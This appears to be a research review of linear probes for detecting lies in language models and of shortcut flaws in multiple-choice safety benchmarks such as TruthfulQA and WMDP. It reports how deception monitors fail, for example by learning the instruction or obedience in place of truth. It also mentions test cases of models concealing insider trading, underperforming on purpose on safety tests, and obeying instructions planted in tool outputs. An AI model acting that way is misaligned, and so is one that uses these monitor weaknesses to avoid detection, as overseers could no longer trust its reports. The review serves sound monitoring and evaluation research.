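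Also in 2016, researchers in natural language processing independently started probing hidden layers. They asked whether a language model's vectors encoded grammar, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb. High accuracy was weaker evidence of this than it seemed, because a probe could also succeed by memorising the usual label for each word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe memorises. They randomly gave each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. The language model could not have learned these random tags, so the probe had to memorise them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

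They probed the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, using a standard collection of annotated sentences.

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, finding which word each word depends on, the same probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, the most popular way to keep probes simple, did not reliably help.

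The linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) on ELMo's second layer than on its first. The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may therefore come from making individual words easier to recognise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the vectors, a measure that also reflects how hard the labels are to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputed the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe, arguing that success also depends on how easily the probe can identify words from the vectors.

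A control task also can't show whether the model uses the information a probe detects. A probe may detect something in one layer that later layers don't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

### True statements and instructed liars

For truth detection, researchers replaced grammatical labels with "true" and "false". A popular 2023 dataset by Azaria and Mitchell contains short statements such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They suit analysis because each makes one claim with a known answer and little else varies between them.

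They are less suitable for training an alarm, because a false statement may be an honest mistake and real answers contain more than isolated facts. A later study found that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. Many sentences are neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found a separate signal for "neither" and an asymmetry in how the models encoded truth and falsehood. In some settings, common probing methods did worse than asking the model directly.

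To detect the intention to deceive, researchers added contrasting instructions. Zou and colleagues placed Azaria and Mitchell's true statements after an instruction to be either honest or untruthful. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025) kept the statements and changed one word of the instructions, according to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026). This default therefore passed from study to study through the reused statements and instructions.

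*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a lie-detection probe. Each example has two versions, one with a prompt that begins "Pretend you are an honest person" and one in which the person is deceptive. The researchers insert the same statement as the model's response in both, and the probe learns to tell from the activations which instruction came first. They leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the completed statement is true.

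This design suits analysis because only the instruction differs between the honest and dishonest examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the resulting probe also worked well on some realistic deception, with an AUROC above 0.96 for detecting models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. But the probe sometimes flagged completely honest responses. The instruction alone determines the training label, so the probe may learn to recognise anything that tends to accompany an instruction to be dishonest, including fiction and role-play.

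### What explains a probe's performance

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on a larger Llama model.

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
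| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. They tried only three layers of Gemma, for example, so the choice of layer could still matter. Even so, the result shows that the wording of the instructions, which a developer could easily copy from an earlier paper, can matter far more than the settings researchers usually tune.

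Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than the content of the statements. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with the probes responding to some other difference between the two instructions.

With the original instruction pair, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 across ten deception datasets. Scores on individual datasets ranged from 0.984, when the model had explicit instructions to lie, to 0.374, when it was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. The original probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive, perhaps because lying would have suited the role better.

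The activations did contain the necessary information. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of deception reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Yoo and Skapars found a similar gap with Llama 3.1 8B in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026). A probe trained on role-play scenarios scored 0.706 on reports that concealed insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Probes trained on the target data, with activations reduced to 100 dimensions, scored 0.936 and 0.869. They suggest that the role-play probe relied heavily on surface features of its training examples.

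### Eight probes on role-play

Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from three language models to test whether earlier probes detected falsehoods or something that accompanied them. They wrote prompts for 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Each model answered about 100 questions per persona, once in character and once as an ordinary assistant. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant got right and the persona got wrong.

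The first test kept each answer with the prompt that had produced it. A probe could do well just by recognising a persona prompt, since every false answer followed one. The second test removed this clue by placing both the true and the false answer after the persona prompt.

A third test separated whether an answer was true from whether it followed instructions. In one example, the model was asked for 7 + 6 and told to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it.

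The table shows AUROC for some of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training examples | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements on their own | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as chat responses | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions, Goldowsky-Dill's version | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Honest and untruthful instructions, Zou's version | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
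| A follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' new mix | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Two of the earlier methods fell below chance when the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The probe trained on different replies to the same prompt performed about the same, as expected if the others had relied on the prompt. The two probes trained on instruction pairs also differed greatly from each other, so using such pairs can't be the whole explanation.

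Nearly every earlier probe did very badly on the obedience test. The only one to score above 0.5 was a minimal probe whose scores often ran in the wrong direction on other tests. In the usual training data, an honest answer is also what a well-behaved assistant should say, so a probe trained on it can detect compliance instead of truth. The new probe avoided this because its training data included instructions to answer questions incorrectly, which made a true answer disobedient. Its perfect score on the obedience test is therefore unsurprising, and its result on the personas is better evidence that it generalises.

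These results depend on the definition of a lie, which included any statement that contradicts the ordinary assistant's beliefs, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. A user could reasonably want a lie detector to ignore such role-play. Even then, a probe should not rate the false answer as more truthful than the true one after the same prompt.

### One token or an average

A part-of-speech tag belongs to a particular word, so linguistic probes use that word's vector. Truth probes often use the last token of a short statement, where the claim is complete, or average over the tokens. Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens hardly mattered in their experiments.

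It mattered a great deal in Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, who developed probes to monitor Google's main language model. These probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, not lies, but they face the same problem of combining tokens into one score. A mean-pooled linear probe computes

score = (1/n) × Σⱼ w · hⱼ

for an input of n tokens. In a 900,000-token input, a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes about 0.01% of the tokens in this average.

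Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes without long inputs because including them made training 22 times as expensive. They then tested the probes on attacks of under 10,000 tokens and on long prompts that contained whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
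|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Highest point of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Highest token scores, 20 sets of weights | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The plain average missed almost every long attack, although it was only moderately worse than the others on short ones. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but every additional token is another chance of a false alarm, and one such probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The last method in the table was a good compromise, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for further experiments. As with PPO's clip range, the choice mattered much more in one setting than in another.

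### Balanced classes and the limits of AUROC

Researchers often train and test probes on equal numbers of honest and deceptive examples. With balanced classes, a probe that guesses randomly or always gives the same answer gets only 50% accuracy. In ordinary use, lies are presumably much rarer, so false alarms can outnumber correct detections, as with toxicity scores. A cutoff of p = 0.5, which is natural for balanced data, may then be far too low.

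AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. It suits comparisons of layers or training methods because it does not depend on a choice of cutoff or on the proportion of positive examples. But AUROC averages over all cutoffs, and someone who uses a probe as an alarm has to pick one.

Suppose a model gives a million honest responses and 1,000 lies, and the operator sets the probe's cutoff so that 1% of honest responses trigger the alarm. That would produce 10,000 false alarms, which would take over 800 hours to check at five minutes each. AUROC alone does not determine the number of false alarms or how many lies the probe would catch. The three imaginary probes below all have an AUROC of 0.95.

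| Pattern of scores | False alarms | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Honest responses and lies follow bell curves of equal width | 10,000 | about 500 |
| 5% of honest responses score above every lie, and the rest below every lie | 10,000 | 0 |
| 95% of lies score above every honest response, and the rest below | 10,000 | 950 |

Real probes have come close to the worst of these cases. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used a probe to predict whether an AI agent would follow instructions planted in its tool outputs. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but with the cutoff set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them. With the cutoff set for 10%, the actual false alarm rate was almost 19%. The 38 cases fell short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance, so the exact detection rate is uncertain. On two other benchmarks, monitors that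 combined activations with visible text had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935 and caught 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting.

Reporting the share of lies caught is not enough either. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested a probe on multiple-choice answers that a model gave under harmful requests. At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the probe caught 76% of the lies, but its AUROC was only 0.31. AUROC can't be lower than the detection rate multiplied by the share of honest answers that the probe does not flag, so that share was at most 0.31 ÷ 0.76, or about 41%. The probe must therefore have flagged at least about 59% of the honest answers.

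False alarms become more likely when a single task gives a detector several chances to raise one, as with the 25 continuations per prompt in RealToxicityPrompts. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per attempt becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten attempts if the errors are independent.

Setting a reliable cutoff requires many honest examples. If a developer sets it at the highest score among m independent honest examples, the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. To be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 5%, the developer needs 59 examples, and a 1% limit requires 299. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent examples, too few even for a 10% limit.

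### The case for probes

Probes need very little extra computation because the monitored model has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the monitor, with comparable accuracy. When they sent only the probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini.

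Better training data can also make probes generalise. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 kinds of source, balanced between honest and deceptive responses and controlled for length. They trained probes on these transcripts and tested them on agents with hidden harmful tasks. The best probes had AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0% on two benchmarks, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the strongest text monitors that could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning. More training data generally improved the results.

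These probes could also separate lies from true answers when the wording was identical. In one experiment, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. A text monitor could not have distinguished the transcripts, while the probe caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false-alarm rate. This is strong evidence of a signal beyond the text, but a 3% rate would still mean 30,000 false alarms per million honest responses. The best-performing probes were small neural networks that combined many layers and tokens, so their success does not show that a simple linear probe is good enough.

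Matching a probe to a particular kind of deception also helps. Natarajan and colleagues wrote instruction pairs for 16 types, such as evasion and forgery. Choosing the best pair for each of their ten datasets raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797, while the best single pair across all ten reached only 0.721. The 0.797 figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose each pair after seeing the results. In a fairer test on artificial examples of each type, the matching probe beat the original for 12 of the 16 types. A developer who knows which kind of deception matters most can therefore benefit from a specialised probe.

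### Which controls remain in use

Interpretability research still uses control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as a check on high probe accuracy. *Refit the Probe* (2026) retrained its probes on shuffled labels. On a task with two equally likely answers, the retrained probes were 49.8% to 50.2% accurate, while the original probes were at least 99.97% accurate.

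*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to test for a specific shortcut. Its probes predict whether transferring a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore created controls by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

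In their main experiments, Natarajan and colleagues and von Klinski and colleagues used neither random-label controls nor probes on untrained networks. Natarajan and colleagues instead trained comparison probes on harmless behaviour such as joking and role-play, and von Klinski and colleagues built tests around specific confounders. Those choices are sensible. Hewitt and Liang's random tags worked as a control because the same words appeared in training and test sentences, so a probe could score well by memorising each word's tag. If every test statement is new, a probe trained on shuffled labels will score about 50%, whether the real probe has learned truth or obedience.

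For a lie detector, the more useful control is to vary what the examples have in common, such as the instruction or the prompt template. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a probe that transferred perfectly between topics, but all the lies used one role-play template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

Deception studies less often test whether the model uses the signal a probe detects. Yoo and Skapars, for example, acknowledge that they did not test whether removing the components they had identified changed the model's behaviour. A lie detector can work without such evidence if the signal reliably accompanies lying. But if the model does not depend on the signal to lie, there is less reason to expect the signal to accompany lying in a new setting.

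## Exam formats in tests of truthfulness and hazardous knowledge

Many safety benchmarks work like multiple-choice school exams. The model chooses one of several answers and gets a point if its choice matches the answer key. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Researchers have used this format for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for WMDP, which tests knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. On both benchmarks, a model or a simple program could get many answers right without seeing the questions.

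### From school exams to MMLU

Schools adopted multiple choice because it is quick to mark. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914, an efficient way to measure pupils' reading comprehension. The US Army used it on a large scale in 1917 for intelligence tests. Marking by hand was still slow, so Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM to automate it. Right-or-wrong marking suits a machine because it only has to compare each answer with a key. Machine marking then helped the format spread to schools, college admissions and driving tests.

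AI researchers first borrowed questions from human exams, which were hard for computers because they required understanding language and facts. With early language models, researchers computed the probability the model assigned to each option separately and took the most probable one as its answer, so the model did not choose between options as a student would. Once models could follow instructions, researchers began to show them the question with all its options and ask for the letter of the answer.

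MMLU, released in 2020, became one of the most widely used multiple-choice benchmarks. It covers 57 subjects, including law, philosophy and high-school biology. Companies began to advertise new models with their multiple-choice scores, which encouraged researchers to write more such tests. Balepur and colleagues counted 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-4 report as multiple choice. They estimate that only about 7% of requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare answers, the skill that multiple-choice questions test. Most of the other requests asked it to write something.

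WMDP inherited the format from these benchmarks. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted an automatic test that other researchers could easily rerun, and they wrote four options for each question. They justify multiple choice in one sentence: "Multiple-choice is a common paradigm to test knowledge in language models." They cite MMLU and a later science benchmark as precedents. The format came to WMDP through Dan Hendrycks, who is the first author of MMLU and also an author of WMDP.

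### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA dates from 2021 and has about 800 questions. It was designed for models to answer in their own words, with people or an automatic grader judging the replies. Each question therefore has several true and several false reference answers, many of them paraphrases of one another, so that a grader could recognise the same claim in different words.

The makers also released a multiple-choice version, which combined one true answer with four or five of the false ones. At first, researchers scored each answer separately, so the model never saw the options together. Later it became common to show all the options at once, and the paraphrases then gave the answer away. The following options are invented, but they show how this works:

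*What happens if you cut an earthworm in half?*

- A. It becomes two worms.
- B. Each half grows into a complete worm.
- C. Both halves survive.
- D. At most one half survives.

A reader who knows nothing about worms can rule out A and B by logic. If either were true, C would be true as well, and only one option can be correct. This answer-implication shortcut raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. By the "odd one out" shortcut, the answer is probably D, because A, B and C are versions of the same claim.

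In January 2025, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner reported that a simple decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no rules, could score 79.6% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA with the question hidden. Random guessing would score about 17% to 20%. The result shows that a test-taker could do well without knowing any of the facts, but not that language models had done so, because whoever builds a decision tree can look for rules that fit this benchmark.

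### The two-option version and its audit

In response, a new version of TruthfulQA gives each question one true and one false answer, so neither is the odd one out. Each false answer was chosen by hand to express the intended misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in length and format.

They also checked whether the old version had misled anyone. Models performed similarly on both versions, and nearly all did slightly better on the new one, which has two options. They reasoned that if the extra options in the old version had given useful hints, capable models would have done better on it. They concluded that past results were probably valid, but recommended the new version because future models might exploit the flaw.

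The comparison is reassuring but not conclusive. A model that guesses is right 50% of the time with the new version's two options and at most 20% of the time with the old version's five or more, so the new version should be easier for any model that is unsure of some answers. A model could therefore have benefited from hints in the old version and still have scored higher on the new one.

The new version had its own weakness. In September 2026, researchers audited it with a classifier that used only six surface features of each answer, such as its length, its hedging and whether it opened with a negation. Even without the question, the classifier told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. The strongest cue was negation, which opened 25% of true answers but only 6% of false ones. This pattern is natural in a test of misconceptions, where the true answer is often "No" followed by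 a correction.

The auditors then removed the pairs that contributed most to these cues, retraining the classifier after each removal. They kept 476 of the 790 pairs, on which the classifier was 52.2% accurate, close to chance. The ranking of 14 open models changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.915 between the full and reduced sets, where 1 means an identical order. Although the surface cues were a real flaw, they had not seriously distorted comparisons between these models.

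The flaw matters more when researchers train on the benchmark. The auditors wrote a separate test in which the false answers had features typical of true ones. A classifier built on a small Llama model was right 26.7% of the time on this test after training on all 790 pairs, and 45.0% after training on the 476. The classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of true answers, much as some lie-detection probes had learned to recognise the instruction.

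The same six features distinguished correct from incorrect answers better on other benchmarks. On part of HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up answers, they achieved an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.715 on two-option TruthfulQA. Answer length accounted for most of the HaluEval result.

Even without shortcuts, TruthfulQA's construct validity has changed as models have improved. In 2021, larger models did worse because they were better at reproducing the misconceptions in their training text, but the most capable models now often score highest. TruthfulQA acknowledges that a good score requires both knowing the facts and tending to state them. If every developer trained its models to be equally truthful, the remaining differences in score would mostly reflect knowledge.

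### WMDP with the questions hidden

WMDP covers biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li and colleagues chose questions about knowledge that is related to making a weapon or a first step towards it, rather than questions that ask how to make one. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The benchmark cost over $200,000 to develop.

They also explained that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. A high score can also overstate what a model knows, because shortcuts can let it answer a question correctly without knowing the fact being tested. The same shortcuts make it harder to tell whether an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge has worked, because a model that has lost the knowledge can still use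 them to guess.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering the training data could keep a model ignorant of biological threats, and found that WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions could often be answered correctly without reading them. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% right, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The paper also gave three language models the options without the questions, which is a kind of negative control. On a sound test the models would have been reduced to guessing, but they scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%.

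All three models chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 biology questions. If they had guessed at random and independently, they would all have been right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed these 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a "robust" set. From their figures, the three models must have got between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions right without seeing them. That is close to chance, but removing questions that all three models got right was bound to lower their scores.

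The researchers also tried a version that shows the model only the question, without the answer options. They calculated the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, correcting for length. Early language models took multiple-choice tests in a similar way. Because the model can't compare the options, it can't look for the odd one out. The researchers excluded questions that make no sense without their options, such as those that begin "Which of the following", which left 1,076 questions.

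### How the shortcuts changed the effect of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered versions. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178 mostly biological terms, or about 8% or 9% of the documents. Their weak filter was the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it passed the flagged documents to a classifier, which restored some.

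The table shows accuracy on each set of questions. The last two columns show the fall in accuracy under each filter as a share of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance (25%).

| Biology questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter | Advantage removed, strong | Advantage removed, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% | 46% | 42% |
| 405 answerable from the options | 73.3% | 49.1% | 56.8% | 50% | 34% |
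| 868 robust questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% | 47% | 51% |
| 1,076 with options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% | all | 84% |

The filtered models scored around 40% on the full benchmark, about 34% on the robust questions, and at or near chance when the options were hidden. Estimates of how much dangerous knowledge filtering had removed would therefore range from less than half, based on the full benchmark, to nearly all, based on the test with hidden options.

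The robust set made less difference than this contrast suggests. It reduced the strong filter's apparent effect from 13 percentage points to 9, because the unfiltered model's score fell too. As a share of the advantage over chance, the strong filter's effect hardly changed. The weak filter's effect grew and exceeded the strong filter's, but only by about seven questions.

A score at chance with the options hidden also does not prove that a model has none of the tested knowledge. That format is harder for every model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose developers had not applied these filters, scored 72.4% on the full benchmark and 46.3% with the options hidden. A model may have learned a fact and still assign a higher probability to a wrong answer because of how that answer is phrased. The amount of remaining knowledge could therefore lie between the two estimates.

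The most surprising result is in the second row of the table, where the strong filter lowered accuracy on the 405 questions by 24 points, more than on any other set. If these questions had been answerable purely from surface patterns such as length, filtering out biology text should have made little difference. Many of them probably do test biology, but can be answered from the options alone. If only one of four options is a true statement about viruses, a model that knows about viruses can select it.

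*BenchMarker* (2026), which presents a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, supports this caution. After accounting for how ten language models reached their answers, it found that their accuracy on questions with and without shortcuts was similar or showed no clear pattern. It concludes that models' success at answering without seeing the question overstates the problem if researchers ignore how the models do it. The robust set is therefore a cautious choice that probably discards some good questions as well as bad ones.

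O'Brien and colleagues also considered whether their filters had only made models worse at taking exams, by removing documents that contained practice questions. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the blocklist flagged. Both gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them barely changed. This is good evidence that the filtered model lacked the knowledge, not just familiarity with the format.

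Their check on general ability was weaker in one respect, because one of its four benchmarks was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. According to Balepur and colleagues, models that see only the answer options can reach higher accuracy on HellaSwag than on any other known benchmark. People wrote its correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two differ in style.

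The cybersecurity questions also have a problem unrelated to the exam format. WMDP includes a set of "forget" texts for research on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge from a finished model. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, searched these texts for keywords from the correct answers and found at least one keyword for 93% of the biology answers but only 46% of the cybersecurity answers. When they read five of the cybersecurity matches, only one text involved the same kind of knowledge as the question. In another match, the question required working out what a short program would print, and the text merely used the word "checksum".

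Five examples are too few to estimate how many questions the texts cover. But a method could remove everything the model had learned from the texts and barely lower its cybersecurity score. Hu and colleagues saw this with their own method, which reduced the score by only three to five points. A method that reduced it much further might have damaged the model's general understanding of computer security.

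### Choosing a letter and answering freely

Exam formats also leave out refusal, which matters for safety. A chatbot may refuse to answer a dangerous question in ordinary conversation, but a benchmark that accepts only a letter has no score for refusing.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice and open formats on WMDP's current set of 3,668 questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For the open version, they removed the answer options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them. They asked the models each open question eight or ten times and searched the replies for typical refusal phrases.

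Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1%. Both models almost never refused when they had to answer with a letter. In that format, they were about as accurate on questions they usually refused in the open-ended version as on questions they never refused. The number of refusals had no statistically significant correlation with whether the chosen letter was correct.

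A multiple-choice answer shows whether the model can recognise a fact, while an open reply also depends on whether the model is willing to provide it. A developer therefore can't use a WMDP score to find out how a chatbot will treat dangerous requests. The evidence comes from two fairly small models, one of which rarely refused, so the size of the difference between formats could be quite different in larger models.

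This criticism applies more to how people interpret the scores than to WMDP itself, which Li and colleagues presented as a test of knowledge. The lack of refusals makes it better at measuring knowledge. An unlearning method that only taught a model to refuse would look successful in an open-ended test, even though anyone who got around the refusals could still get the knowledge. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting both formats together.

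### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Tests of language models took their marking scheme from exams along with the questions. When answers are marked only right or wrong, a student who doesn't know the answer loses nothing by guessing, and neither does a language model. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models still hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods. In one of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

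If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

and its expected score for "I don't know" is 0. Answering is better whenever p is above zero, even if the chance of being right is one in 365.

The marking can also rank the less reliable of two models higher. Suppose that both can answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 of them right, and scores about 70. A leaderboard would put the second model ahead, although a user who relied on its answers would be misled about 30 times.

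Exams do less harm to students than to language models because they are only a small part of how people learn. Kalai and colleagues point out that someone who makes up a birthday outside school will soon be embarrassed. Language models face exam-style tests far more of the time, and developers compete on the results.

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues checked how ten influential benchmarks treated uncertainty. Nine of them, including tests of mathematics, programming and following instructions, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its grading instructions, a reply that does not help the user gets 3 or 4 points and a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a partly false answer. The marking in some of these benchmarks may have changed since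 then.

Hallucinations begin in pretraining, before any such test, so marking can't be the whole explanation. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model trained to imitate text will make errors on facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. They use marking to explain why later training fails to remove these errors. Their account of the incentives is persuasive, but they did not train models under different marking schemes to measure how much the scheme matters.

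### Penalties for wrong answers

Their proposed remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions set a confidence level, t, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above that level. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering is then worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

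Multiplying by 1 − t gives

p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t

and adding pt to both sides leaves p > t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer exactly when its confidence is above the stated level.

At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3 points. (The paper's text gives this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is exactly 75% confident would gain 1 point three times out of four and lose 3 points the fourth time, and so break even. The table shows the expected score for answering at other levels of confidence.

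| Confidence in the answer | No penalty (t = 0) | Lose 1 point (t = 0.5) | Lose 3 points (t = 0.75) | Lose 9 points (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.25 | −0.50 | −2.00 | −6.50 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

Even the smallest of these penalties, 1 point per wrong answer, would reverse the order of the two models in the earlier example. The model that guessed would fall from 70 to 40, while the one that answered "I don't know" instead would stay at 60. A penalty of only a third of a point would reduce the expected gain from blind guessing among four options to zero.

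Earlier tests of hallucination had also penalised errors, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues think the penalty should be stated because, if it were hidden, cautious and bold models would do best under different penalties, and developers would never agree on the right one. If the penalty is stated, a single model could do best at every level by adjusting its behaviour. Kalai and colleagues also want to change the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests of hallucination, since a model that did well on one new test could still score lower on all the others by declining to guess.

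Some benchmarks already score models on their stated confidence, but a model can score well on this and still give users false answers. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 very hard questions, reports calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that answered every question wrongly and stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

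The proposal simplifies real use in other ways. It treats every wrong answer as equally bad, whether it gets a date wrong by one day or gives a dangerous dose of medicine. It suits short factual questions better than a biography, which may contain forty correct statements and two false ones. It also leaves out ways a model can express doubt without refusing to answer, such as saying "in the autumn" when it isn't sure of the day. Kalai and colleagues accept these limits and argue that three categories of answer are still better than two.

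Researchers have since applied the idea to training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes several methods that reward correct answers, penalise errors and allow the model to abstain. Most build in a single level of caution, so the model can't become more careful when a user needs it to be. An earlier method put the level in the prompt, but models reportedly didn't learn to behave differently at different levels. The paper's method trains a model to decide whether to answer based on the level in the prompt. These results suggest that stating a penalty in a benchmark may not be enough, since a model also has to learn how to respond to it.

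### Safeguards that test designers already had

Balepur and colleagues argue that researchers should not abandon multiple choice. Education researchers have studied the format's weaknesses for decades and have remedies for most of them. On this view, AI researchers adopted the format without those remedies.

One safeguard against guessing is to penalize wrong answers. India's engineering and medical entrance exams and the American Mathematics Competitions use or have used such penalties, and the SAT once did. Schools rarely use them, partly because they make students anxious, but Balepur and colleagues don't consider this a reason to avoid them when testing language models. In other schemes, students earn partial credit for partial knowledge by assigning a probability to each option or crossing out the options they are sure are wrong.

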